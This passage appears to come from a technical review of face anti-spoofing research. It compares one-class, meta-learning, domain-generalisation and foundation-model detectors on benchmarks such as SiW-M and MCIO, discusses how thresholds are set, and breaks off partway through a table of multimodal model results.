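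In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on SiW-Mv2, two early one-class networks had mean ACERs of 48.5% and 50.8%, about as good as guessing. One of them, from 2020, simulates fakes by sampling around the average live face in feature space, but real attacks may not lie there. Two methods from 2024 did much better. Hyp-OC, with a mean ACER of 23.4%, also simulates fakes by sampling, but it maps faces into a curved feature space and tries to remove identity information. OC-SCMNet, with a mean ACER of 28.2%, trains a generator to produce an empty map for a live face and random marks for a possible fake.

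Known attacks can help even when the final model describes only live faces. George and Marcel (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, report results for an earlier detector of theirs. The detector uses labelled attacks to learn features in which live faces lie close together, then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the live faces alone. It had a mean ACER of 14.9% on the original SiW-M, slightly better than the Deep Tree Network. Obfuscation make-up and transparent masks remained its worst types, with 44.6% and 39.2% accepted.

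### Practising on new attacks

Other methods keep the known attacks in training and use them to prepare the network for unknown ones. *Learning Meta Model for Zero- and Few-shot Face Anti-spoofing* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents AIM-FAS, which does this with meta-learning, training a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to adapt.

Each task has a support set of 20 images for adapting the network and a query set of 30 images for testing it. In a zero-shot task, the support set contains one known live category and one known attack category, while the query images come from a newly drawn live category and attack category. In a five-shot task, five faces from each of the new categories replace half of the support set. Starting from weights $\theta^{(0)}=\theta$, the network adapts to the support set in several steps:

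$$\theta^{(j+1)} = \theta^{(j)} - \alpha\gamma^{j}\,\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{support}}\!\left(\theta^{(j)}\right).$$

After $u$ steps, training adjusts the starting point according to the errors on the query set:

$$(\theta,\alpha,\gamma) \leftarrow (\theta,\alpha,\gamma) - \beta\,\nabla_{(\theta,\alpha,\gamma)} \mathcal L_{\text{query}}\!\left(\theta^{(u)}\right).$$

The second update adjusts the initial weights so that a few steps on known faces also improve decisions about unfamiliar ones. It adjusts the step size too, through $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues generated 100,000 such tasks for training.

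In the hardest test of AIM-FAS on new attacks, the training data are prints and replays from three datasets, and the test tasks come from three others, which add 3D masks. With no examples of the new categories, AIM-FAS had an ACER of 8.4%, compared with 13.5% for the same network trained in the usual way. One example of each new category lowered its ACER to 7.3%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, but five lowered it to 3.1%. Removing the known faces from the support set raised the five-shot ACER to 7.7%.

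These averages cover masks together with new kinds of prints and replays, so the error on masks alone could be higher. Qin and colleagues also did not test the method on SiW-M. The five-shot result, unlike the zero-shot one, shows how quickly a developer might repair a detector after someone has caught and labelled a few examples of a new attack. Five examples helped much less when the images changed from colour to infrared, where the ACER fell only from 31.0% to 27.3%.

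Hong, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing with Unknown Attacks*, train on simulated attacks instead. Their system has two copies of a network, a detector and a generator, each divided into three blocks. The generator learns to imitate the detector's output after the first and second blocks, but not after the third. An image that passes through one or two generator blocks and then returns to the detector produces features fairly close to the detector's own. An image that passes through all three generator blocks produces more unusual features. They use both kinds of features as simulated unknown attacks.

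The labels of these samples express uncertainty. If the detector knows $K$ attack types and live faces, it has $K+1$ classes, and the target for a simulated sample is

$$\hat y = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K+1}\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $y$ is the label of the original image. Take prints and replays as the two known types. For a nearby sample made from a print, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the target is 1/6 live, 2/3 print and 1/6 replay. For an unusual sample, $\alpha$ is 1 and each class gets 1/3. Two of the three classes are attacks, so even this neutral target gives a total probability of 2/3 to the image being fake.

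Hong and colleagues trained on print-and-replay datasets and tested on WMCA, which adds masks, mannequins and glasses. Their method had an HTER of 20.6%, compared with 22.4% for a recent domain-generalisation method. On CelebA-Spoof, the HTERs were 21.4% and 25.1%. These gains are modest, and the test sets contain familiar prints and replays as well as new attack types. Hong and colleagues compared results with and without the simulated samples only on the MCIO benchmark, where the samples lowered the mean HTER from 9.3% to 7.1%. This is good evidence that the samples help with new cameras and rooms, but their effect on new attack types is less certain.

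### Starting from a pretrained network

Anti-spoofing datasets are small, so a network trained only on them learns from a narrow range of images. George and Marcel therefore started with a vision transformer already trained to classify ordinary photographs. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. They replaced the network's last layer with a live-or-fake output and trained only that layer.

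The method was tested on HQ-WMCA, which has 2,904 recordings and 51 live subjects. The threshold was set to reject 1% of live faces in separate development data. The mean ACER over eight held-out attack types was 9.2%, compared with 15.6% for the best of three convolutional networks. Flexible masks, paper masks, mannequins and tattoos each had an ACER below 3%. The ACER was 9.5% for rigid masks, 12.4% for replays, 15.9% for glasses and 25.8% for make-up.

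George and Marcel got worse results when they trained more of the network. Retraining every layer raised the mean ACER to 14.6% and the ACER for glasses from 15.9% to 44.9%. They attribute this to overfitting, because the dataset is too small for training so many weights. The pretrained features separated many fakes from live faces before any anti-spoofing training.

On SiW-M the same approach had a mean EER of 6.7%, against 16.1% for the Deep Tree Network and 12.0% for George and Marcel's earlier one-class detector. The EER overstates the performance of all three, because its threshold is set using scores for the held-out attack. The pretraining photographs may also have included masks, glasses and make-up, so these types were not necessarily new to the network even though they were missing from the anti-spoofing training data.

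Jiang and colleagues combined pretrained features with one-class detection. Their method uses CLIP, which converts images and text into vectors and gives matching pairs similar vectors. It keeps CLIP's image and text encoders fixed and learns prompts, strings of numbers that replace words in the text input. One prompt represents live faces and 12 represent unknown fakes. At test time, the method checks whether the image's vector is closer to the live prompt's vector or to the average of the fake prompts' vectors.

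Training uses only images of live faces. It pulls the live prompt towards these images and pushes the fake prompts away, while another loss keeps the 12 fake prompts different from one another. Because pushing alone could move the fake prompts anywhere, a further loss keeps their average near that of 21 written descriptions of spoofing clues, which Jiang and colleagues compiled from ChatGPT's answers. The method therefore uses information about attacks, but only from text. On silicone masks from a new dataset, removing the descriptions at the decision stage raised the ACER only from 4.8% to 5.2%, while removing the learned fake prompts raised it to 9.1%.

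The next table gives the ACER for each type in SiW-Mv2, with live training faces from the same dataset and from WMCA. The video counts are inferred from the reported rates. For silicone masks, for example, the rates for different methods are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 videos. The counts for the 14 types add up to 915, the number of attack videos in the database.

| Attack type | Attack videos | ACER, same dataset (%) | ACER, new dataset (%) |
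|---|---|---|---|
| Half mask | 72 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Paper mask | 17 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Transparent mask | 60 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Silicone mask | 17 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mannequin | 40 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Partial eye | 57 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Funny-eye glasses | 179 | 35.2 | 40.5 |
| Partial mouth | 29 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| Paper glasses | 76 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Replay | 98 | 6.8 | 27.6 |
| Print | 135 | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| Cosmetic make-up | 52 | 23.8 | 28.1 |
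| Impersonation make-up | 61 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Obfuscation make-up | 22 | 22.8 | 38.1 |
| Mean over types | | 12.1 | 18.9 |

The mean error of 12.1% is about half that of Hyp-OC in the same test. The worst types now include glasses, half masks and two kinds of make-up, but not transparent masks, which defeated the earlier networks. When the live training faces came from WMCA, error increased most for replays, followed by obfuscation make-up and prints. Tests on WMCA showed a similar pattern. When the training faces came from SiW-Mv2, the mean error rose from 4.2% to 15.2%, and the error for replays rose from 5.2% to 29.5%. Changing both the camera and the attack type (covariate and semantic shift) thus makes detection considerably harder than changing the attack type alone.

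Hyp-OC did better than the prompts on one important type, obfuscation make-up. With training faces from WMCA, its ACER was 20.0%, compared with their 38.1%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the prompts' weakness here and point out that heavy make-up changes little except texture and reflection.

They also compared their method with CoOp, an older prompt-learning method, which they trained on live faces and on attacks other than the held-out type. Despite the additional data, CoOp's mean ACER on the new dataset was 30.0%. CoOp had only one prompt for all fakes and the newer method had 12, so this result does not prove that training on attack images does harm. *SLIP* (2025), another one-class method built on language and images, checks whether an object associated with spoofing covers the face. In tests with masks, prints and replays as the unseen types, it outperformed earlier one-class methods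 and was competitive with methods trained on attacks.

### How new a held-out type is

Holding out one attack type leaves similar types in the training data. A network tested on paper glasses has trained on funny-eye glasses, and one tested on prints has trained on replays. The Deep Tree Network detected every held-out print, and in its feature space those prints lay among the replays and silicone masks. If an attacker invented a whole new family of fakes, the training data would contain no similar types.

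*Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (August 2026) trains on one of the four MCIO datasets, which contain only prints and replays, and tests on all the attack types in SiW-Mv2 or HQ-WMCA. Training therefore leaves out most attack types similar to the unseen ones. This changes more than holding out one type does, because the cameras and rooms are also new.

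The method keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and adds eight small learned vectors, called primitives, at each of four depths. Each primitive responds to a particular kind of local evidence in the image patches, such as an odd reflection or a sharp boundary. The network then weights the primitives based on the whole image and combines them into one description of a live face and one of a fake. This resembles the Deep Tree Network's routing, except that the network can use several kinds of evidence for one image instead of sending it to a single leaf.

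Averaged over the four training datasets, the HTER was 22.3% on SiW-Mv2 and 22.5% on HQ-WMCA. The next-best methods had 31.6% and 26.6%, and the Deep Tree Network had 43.6% and 40.5%. The results depended heavily on the training dataset. On SiW-Mv2, the HTER was 10.1% after training on CASIA-FASD but between 23.9% and 29.4% after training on the others. In the CASIA-FASD experiment, most attack types had error rates below 3%, although the training data contained no masks. Obfuscation and cosmetic make-up had the highest error rates. Networks can therefore detect new masks without training on related attack types, at least when they start with strong pretrained features.

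It is harder to say how much of this is due to the primitives. With a smaller version of CLIP, the HTER in the CASIA-FASD experiment rose from 10.1% to 23.4%. The strongest competing method had 13.7% on the same test, so a fair comparison of the two designs would need pretrained networks of equal size.

That experiment was also used to compare different numbers of primitives, and it gave the method's best result. Part of the gap between 10.1% and the other three figures may come from settings that suit this test in particular. CASIA-FASD may also be better training data, since the strongest rival did far better with it than with the other three datasets.

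Older work has the same problem. Liu and colleagues used funny-eye glasses to compare ways of combining their two scores, kept the one with the lowest error, and then included funny-eye glasses among the 13 held-out results. Jiang and colleagues used silicone masks to examine the number of prompts and the weights of their losses. Neither group trained on images of the held-out type, but that type still influenced the design. Developers cannot make such comparisons for an attack that nobody has seen.

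An attack type can also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the attack. Liu and colleagues filmed most of SiW-M in high definition, but they took the impersonation make-up from lower-resolution YouTube videos because they had no special make-up artists. Two of the convolutional networks that George and Marcel tested accepted none of these attacks, but they accepted 94% and 100% of the obfuscation make-up, which was filmed in high definition. Some of the success on impersonation make-up may therefore come from recognising YouTube video.

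Results for individual attack types are imprecise when there are few videos of that type. SiW-Mv2 has 17 silicone-mask videos, so one additional mistake changes the APCER by almost six percentage points. A detector that misses none of the 17 could still have a true APCER of up to about 20%, at 95% confidence. Counting frames, as Liu and colleagues did, produces far more test samples, but frames from one video show the same person in the same mask and add little independent evidence. The poor result for funny-eye glasses is based on 179 videos and is much more reliable than the excellent result for silicone masks, but the mean over types weights them equally.

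## Experiments that hold out a whole dataset

To test a network under new conditions, researchers hold out a whole dataset instead of one attack type. On the MCIO benchmark, they hold out each of the four datasets in turn and train on the other three. They report the HTER and AUC of all four tests and usually compare methods by the mean HTER.

Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used this test in what later researchers describe as the first attempt at domain generalisation in face anti-spoofing. The four datasets differ in lighting, background and equipment. For example, the replays in CASIA-FASD use an iPad, while those in OULU-NPU use a desktop monitor and a laptop. An ordinary binary network performs poorly under such changes, with a mean HTER of 32.1% in the comparison by Jia, Zhang and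 colleagues (2020) in *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*.

### Training methods from 2019 to 2024

Shao and colleagues' method, MADDG, tries to keep only the cues that all training datasets share. It first trains a separate feature extractor $M_i$ to tell live faces from fakes in each dataset $X_i$. A shared network $G$ then learns to produce features that resemble those of every extractor at once, while discriminators $D_1,\dots,D_N$ learn to spot the difference:

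$$\min_G \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\in X}\big[\log D_i(G(x))\big] + \mathbb E_{x\in X_i}\big[\log\big(1-D_i(M_i(x))\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $X$ contains the images from all training datasets. A visible screen bezel may help in one dataset, but it does not help $G$ to match the extractors of the others. A second loss pulls faces with the same label together and pushes live and fake faces apart, both within and between datasets. This is necessary because a replay of a woman's face may look more like her live face than another person's live face does. The network also learns to predict depth. The mean HTER of MADDG was 23.1%.

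Jia and colleagues objected that fakes from different datasets have too little in common to align. Their method, SSDG, relies on the same asymmetry as one-class detection, that live faces vary less than fakes. It therefore aligns only the live faces. A discriminator $D$ guesses which dataset a live face comes from, and the feature network $G$ learns to make the guess harder:

$$\min_D \max_G \; -\mathbb E_{(x,n)\,\in\,\text{live}}\big[\log D_n(G(x))\big],$$

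where $D_n$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct dataset $n$. Another loss gathers all live faces into one cluster and keeps the fakes of each dataset in a cluster of their own. The intended result is a compact live region surrounded by scattered fakes, so that a fake from a fourth dataset is more likely to fall outside the live region.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Shuffled Style Assembly for Face Anti-Spoofing*, divided the features in another way. Their network, SSAN, extracts "content", such as the shape of the face, and "style", such as texture and brightness. Style contains traces of the attack as well as traces of the camera. To separate the two, SSAN combines the content of one image with the style of another, using a standard operation from image generation:

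$$\text{AdaIN}(x,\gamma,\beta) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta.$$

It removes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the content features $x$ and substitutes values $\gamma$ and $\beta$ computed from the other image's style. Let $a_i$ be the features of image $i$ with its own style and $b_i$ its features with the borrowed style. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contra}} = -\sum_i e_i \cos(a_i,b_i),$$

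with $e_i=1$ if the two images have the same label and $e_i=-1$ if they do not. If a print from OULU-NPU borrows its style from a replay in CASIA-FASD, its features should stay where they were. If it borrows from a live face, they should move away. Differences between cameras therefore have to stop affecting the features, while differences between live and fake faces have to keep affecting them. Fang and Damer later found that mixing the styles of live and fake images at random did harm, but SSAN takes the labels of both images into account. Without the contrastive loss, its mean HTER rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

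A year later, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, argued against removing information about the domain at all. The training data cover too few domains for a network to learn features that stay the same in a new one. Mixing domains in feature space also invites mistakes, such as comparing blurred live faces from one dataset with sharp fakes from another. Their method, SA-FAS, instead keeps the datasets apart and makes the direction from live to fake the same in each. It trains a shared feature network $\phi$ with one linear classifier $\beta_e$ per dataset:

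$$\min_{\phi,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_E}\; \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(\phi,\beta_e) + \lambda\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}, \qquad \beta_e \leftarrow \alpha\beta_e + (1-\alpha)\beta_{e'}.$$

$R_e$ is the classification loss on dataset $e$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}$ gives every combination of dataset and label its own tight cluster. Because $\alpha$ is 0.995, each update on the right moves a classifier 0.5% of the way towards the most distant of the others, $\beta_{e'}$. By the end of training, the classifiers are nearly identical, and their average is used to score new images.

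A change of camera does not affect the scores if it moves faces at right angles to this common direction, but if it moves them along that direction, it adds roughly the same amount to every score. Having a shared direction does not prevent this shift.

Le and Woo (2024), in *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, changed the optimisation instead of the feature space. Their method, GAC-FAS, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The idea is that such a "flat" minimum also tolerates changes in the data. For each training dataset $i$, the method finds a small step $\hat\epsilon_i$ that increases the loss on that dataset most steeply. It then minimises

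$$\mathcal L(\theta) + \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal L\big(\theta+\hat\epsilon_i-\gamma\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\big), \qquad \hat\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)\rVert},$$

together with a regularisation term. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal L$ for the loss on all $k$ training datasets and $\mathcal L_i$ for the loss on one of them. To a first approximation, each term in the sum equals

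$$\mathcal L(\theta+\hat\epsilon_i) - \gamma\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\hat\epsilon_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(\theta).$$

The dot product is large when the gradient at the shifted weights points the same way as the ordinary gradient. For gradients of (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.7), it is 1.15. If the second gradient were (−0.8, 0.7), the dot product would be −0.45 and the loss would be higher. Training therefore favours weights at which the datasets produce similar gradients.

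### Why the error rates fell

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists mean HTERs that fall from 11.29% for SSDG-R, the better version of SSDG, to 6.52% for GAC-FAS. Methods that also use text, such as FLIP, CFPL and I-FAS, have even lower errors. The next table shows the published figures alongside end-of-training results from Sun and colleagues and from Le and Woo.

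| Method | Year | Published mean HTER (%) | Mean HTER at end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG | 2019 | 23.1 | – |
| SSDG-R | 2020 | 11.29 | 20.5 |
| SSAN-R | 2022 | 9.82 | 27.3 |
| SA-FAS | 2023 | 7.83 | 14.1 |
| GAC-FAS | 2024 | 6.52 | 12.5 |

The largest improvement, from MADDG to SSDG-R, came mostly from a different network architecture. Jia and colleagues tested SSDG and a baseline that aligned live and fake faces alike, each with both MADDG's network and ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. Switching to ResNet-18 lowered mean HTER from 23.1% to 12.9% for the baseline and from 20.8% to 11.3% for SSDG. Aligning only the live faces, as SSDG does, lowered it by about two percentage points with either network. Pretraining may also have contributed, since Le and Woo used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ordinary photographs and describe this as consistent with earlier methods.

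The gap between the last two columns comes instead from how researchers choose which stage of training to report. A network's error on the unseen dataset can rise and fall from one pass through the training data to the next. Researchers using MCIO conventionally save a snapshot after each pass and report the lowest test error among them. Someone deploying the network in a new place has no labelled attacks from there, so they cannot tell which snapshot is best. Sun and colleagues therefore averaged the results of the last ten passes. This nearly doubled the reported errors of SSDG-R and SA-FAS and almost tripled that of SSAN-R.

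Averaging also changes the ranking. SSAN-R beats SSDG-R when both use their best snapshots but does much worse at the end of training. Sun and colleagues suggest that adversarial losses make training unstable, although SSDG also uses one. They also trained a ResNet-18 with the ordinary classification loss and no method for handling new domains. Its mean HTER at the end of training was 17.2%, lower than SSDG-R's or SSAN-R's. Sun and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and those methods might have done better with other settings. Still, much of the apparent progress before 2023 may have come from picking the snapshot that happened to test best.

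SA-FAS and GAC-FAS still have the lowest errors in the last column, so their advantage does not depend entirely on the choice of snapshot, but it is smaller than in the published figures. SA-FAS lowers the mean HTER by about three percentage points compared with ordinary training. With OULU-NPU as the unseen dataset, GAC-FAS had an HTER of 9.9% at the end of training, compared with 12.0% for standard sharpness-aware minimisation.

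### Training on fewer datasets, and testing on more

Jia and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test with only two training datasets, MSU-MFSD (M) and Idiap Replay-Attack (I). They tested on CASIA-FASD (C) or OULU-NPU (O). The table compares the HTERs, in percent, with those from training on three datasets.

| Method | C, three datasets | C, two datasets | O, three datasets | O, two datasets |
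|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG-M | 23.1 | 31.9 | 25.2 | 36.0 |
| SSAN-M | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.5 | 29.4 |
| GAC-FAS | 8.2 | 16.9 | 8.6 | 17.9 |

The 30% error for SSAN often appears under the wrong name. The 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues lists it for SSAN-R, the version with ResNet-18, but Wang and colleagues reported it for SSAN-M, which uses a different network. SSAN-M already had a higher error than SSAN-R with three training datasets, so its error rose by less than a comparison with SSAN-R would suggest. With two training datasets, the error of GAC-FAS was about half that of SSAN-M, but double what it was with three.

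Part of the problem is having fewer images. For the test on CASIA-FASD, dropping OULU-NPU from the training data removes 720 of 990 live videos. Variety seems to matter as well. For the test on OULU-NPU, dropping CASIA-FASD removes only 150 of 420 live videos, yet the error of GAC-FAS rises just as much. CASIA-FASD contains both low- and high-resolution images and is the only one of the four datasets with bent and cut prints. Better pretrained features reduce the dependence on variety. A fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels, had HTERs of 8.3% and 12.1% with two datasets in the 2026 benchmark.

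Wang and colleagues instead combined twelve datasets, whose attacks included masks, make-up and waxworks. They trained on six and tested on the other six, then swapped the groups. They reported the share of attacks caught at a threshold that rejects 1% of live faces, rather than HTER. They set this threshold on the pooled live faces of all test datasets, so a single value had to suit every camera.

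| Method | Attacks caught, first split (%) | Attacks caught, second split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| SSDG-R | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| SSAN-R | 25.6 | 47.1 |

All three networks caught about 90% of attacks at the same rejection rate when trained on all twelve datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, SSDG-R did far worse than the plain network, despite its good results on MCIO. SSAN-R did best but still missed more than half of the attacks in both splits. New cameras and new attack types both contribute to these failures, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It gives a better idea than MCIO of how such a network would behave in a service that supports many kinds of phone and allows few false alarms.

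### DINOFAS

The methods above all predate 2025, and most newer work starts from larger pretrained networks. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adapts DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It keeps most of DINOv3's weights fixed and trains small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

DINOFAS does not use an ordinary classifier to produce the spoof score. It learns a prototype $c$, a vector that represents a typical live face, and measures how far an image's features $z$ are from it:

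$$d(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

Dividing by the lengths makes only the directions matter, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2. Training uses both live faces and attacks. The loss for an image is

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}\text{softplus}\!\left(\dfrac{d(x)-0.5}{0.1}\right) & \text{if it is live},\\[2ex] 5\;\text{softplus}\!\left(\dfrac{1.6-d(x)}{0.1}\right) & \text{if it is an attack},\end{cases}$$

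where $\text{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$ is close to zero for strongly negative $u$ and close to $u$ for large positive $u$. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29° from the prototype, and 1.6 to about 106°. At a distance of 0.7, a live face has a loss of about 2.1 and an attack a loss of 45. Training therefore pushes hard against attacks that look live. It does not require different attacks to resemble one another, as long as all are far from the prototype.

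Three additions support this loss. One part of the network mixes the styles of different images with the same label, much as Fang and Damer did. A separate branch learns to classify the attack type, but its errors do not change the shared features. Another loss keeps this branch's features different from those that determine the spoof score.

On MCIO, DINOFAS had a mean HTER of 9.09%. The results for the individual datasets vary widely.

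| Unseen dataset | DINOv3 with LoRA and an ordinary classifier, HTER (%) | DINOFAS, HTER (%) | DINOFAS trained on synthetic data, HTER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 13.33 | 3.75 | 25.83 |
| CASIA-FASD | 11.85 | 7.59 | 31.30 |
| Idiap Replay-Attack | 8.87 | 17.25 | 9.12 |
| OULU-NPU | 9.34 | 7.77 | 19.40 |
| Mean | 10.85 | 9.09 | 21.41 |

DINOFAS improved on the ordinary classifier for three datasets but made nearly twice as many errors on Idiap Replay-Attack. Its mean AUC was also slightly lower, at 94.4% against 94.8%. The prototype alone does not explain the improvement in HTER, because a version with the prototype loss and style mixing, but without the other two losses, had a mean HTER of 14.16%, worse than the ordinary classifier. Versions missing only one component had errors of 12% to 14%.

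Nearly every partial version does worse than a simple baseline while the complete one does better, which is unusual. The components may work only together. Ibrahim and colleagues also used the MCIO tests to compare network sizes, loss weights and positions for the style-mixing part, and their headline result comes from the best combination. Some of its advantage may therefore not carry over to a fifth dataset.

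The mean of 9.09% is the lowest in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, but they leave out SA-FAS and GAC-FAS, whose published means are 7.83% and 6.52%. The figures may also come from different test videos. MSU-MFSD has 70 live videos and 210 attacks, so an HTER computed on all of them is a multiple of 1/420, as is the 7.38% for SSDG-R (31/420). The 3.75% for DINOFAS is not a multiple of 1/420, but it equals 9/240, and the other results that Ibrahim and colleagues obtained on this dataset are also multiples of 1/240. This fits a test with 40 live videos and 120 attacks, or 20 of the 35 people. In a test of that size, one more rejected live video raises the HTER by 1.25 percentage points.

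For the last column of the table, DINOFAS was trained only on SynthASpoof, a dataset of synthetic faces. Synthetic data are attractive because collecting real faces is expensive and raises privacy concerns. The mean HTER of 21.41% was the lowest among the compared methods (the next best was 23.27%), but still far too high for a bank. Surprisingly, synthetic training gave a much better result on Idiap Replay-Attack than training on the three real datasets did. The AUC on that dataset also rose, from 86.1% to 96.6%, so the choice of threshold alone does not explain the improvement. Evidently, how well the training data match the target can matter more than whether they are real.

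### New conditions, familiar attacks

The four MCIO datasets contain only prints and replays, so Yu and colleagues classify the benchmark as a "cross-dataset intra-type" test, meaning that the model is tested on a new dataset whose attack types also appear in training. Shao and colleagues write about generalising to "unseen" attacks, but their reasoning depends on the new attacks also using paper or screens. Sun and colleagues state in a footnote that their work concerns prints and replays.

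The attacks differ somewhat across datasets, but they are variations on known types. A network tested on CASIA-FASD has not been trained on cut or bent prints, and every test involves unfamiliar screens or printers. Le and Woo separately trained GAC-FAS on prints and replays from three of the datasets and tested it on 3D attacks from CelebA-Spoof. The AUC was 89.3%, compared with 95.2% to 98.9% in its four MCIO tests. Since the people and cameras were new in both cases, the 3D attacks probably account for much of the drop, although CelebA-Spoof may also be a harder domain. The experiments with held-out masks and make-up more directly measure how poorly networks handle new attack types.

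MCIO also doesn't show which change in conditions causes an error. OULU-NPU has its own tests that vary one condition at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues obtained an ACER of 0.17% with one phone camera held out and the rest of the dataset available for training, and 2.92% when the surroundings, attack equipment and camera all changed within the dataset. Training on three other datasets raised the error on OULU-NPU to 7.77%. A new camera by itself may therefore be much less of a problem than a new dataset, which also brings different people, filming habits and image processing.

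### Setting the threshold

A deployed network needs a threshold before it checks its first customer in a new place. In an invented example, a network gives spoof scores to five live faces and five attacks in its old domain, and the developers choose a threshold of 0.5. In the new domain, a different camera raises every score by 0.3.

| | Old domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Live scores | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 |
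| Attack scores | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BPCER at threshold 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| APCER at threshold 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| HTER at threshold 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
| Lowest HTER at any threshold | 10% | 10% |

The AUC stays at 0.96 because adding the same number to every score does not change their order. In both domains, the attack scores higher than the live user in 24 of the 25 possible pairs. But at the old threshold, the system now turns away three of the five live users. A researcher allowed to use the test labels can move the threshold to 0.8 and report an HTER of 10%, which hides this failure. If the new camera had instead lowered every score by 0.3, the AUC would still be 0.96, but the old threshold would let in every attack.

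A developer can fix part of this without any attack samples by filming volunteers with the new camera to see how high the scores of live faces have become. In the example, a threshold just above 0.75 would admit all five users, but the developer would have to test attacks to learn how many it accepts.

The main papers rarely say how they set the threshold behind their HTERs. The evaluation sections for SSDG, SSAN, SA-FAS and GAC-FAS give no rule. For MADDG, the instructions that Shao and colleagues published with their code tell users to save a score for each test frame and compute both AUC and HTER from those scores, with no mention of separate data for choosing a threshold. Only the 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues states that its threshold comes from the test set, at the point where the two error rates are equal. An HTER computed this way is the EER of the test data, and it measures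 how well the network ranks faces, not how well a threshold carries over to a new place.

Ibrahim and colleagues set the threshold for DINOFAS by maximising Youden's index on "the corresponding validation split". Youden's index is the share of attacks caught minus the share of live faces rejected, which gives

$$J = (1-\text{APCER}) - \text{BPCER} = 1 - 2\,\text{HTER}.$$

Maximising it therefore minimises the HTER on the data in the split. The paper does not specify whether those data come from the three training datasets or the unseen one. If they come from the training datasets, the 9.09% includes the error added by applying a threshold chosen on them to a new domain. If they come from the unseen one, the 9.09% excludes that error, even if the validation and test videos show different people. Such a split could have come from the 15 people apparently missing from the MSU-MFSD test.

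The results are consistent with a threshold that suits the unseen data well. If live and attack scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC of 86.1% on Idiap Replay-Attack would imply an EER of about 22%, but the reported HTER is 17.25%. The HTERs on the other three datasets are also lower than this calculation gives. Differently shaped score distributions could produce the same pattern, so it does not show which data Ibrahim and colleagues used to set the threshold.

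## Tests of pretrained vision and language models

DINOFAS and several of the methods for new attack types start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, whereas none of the four MCIO datasets shows more than 55 people. A foundation model may already have learned what paper, screens and skin look like through many cameras, in which case it would only have to learn from a small anti-spoofing dataset which of these features matter.

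Developers can use a pretrained model in several ways, which require different amounts of training. Most involve the model's image encoder, which turns an image into a vector.

| Use | What developers train | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing | A written question to InternVL3-8B |
| Linear probe | One final layer | About 3,200 weights on top of the encoder InternViT-6B |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Small matrices inside the network and a final layer | 295,938 weights in CLIP's image encoder |
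| Training with text | Usually many millions of weights, with text as a guide | 170 million weights in FLIP |

### Prompting a model without training it

In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) prompted 16 multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. The models have 2 to 13 billion parameters and are all open-weight, so anyone can download them. The researchers asked each model whether a face image showed a real person or a presentation attack, such as a printed photo or screen replay. The model had to answer with a number from 0 (definitely an attack) to 1 (definitely live), so the researchers could set a threshold. The table gives the ACER of six of the models, in percent.

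| Model | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Idiap Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 10.4 | 38.0 | 40.6 | 31.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.1 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 39.5 | 31.3 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 35.6 | 26.2 | 44.7 | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.9 | 28.4 | 52.1 | 42.4 | 39.0 |
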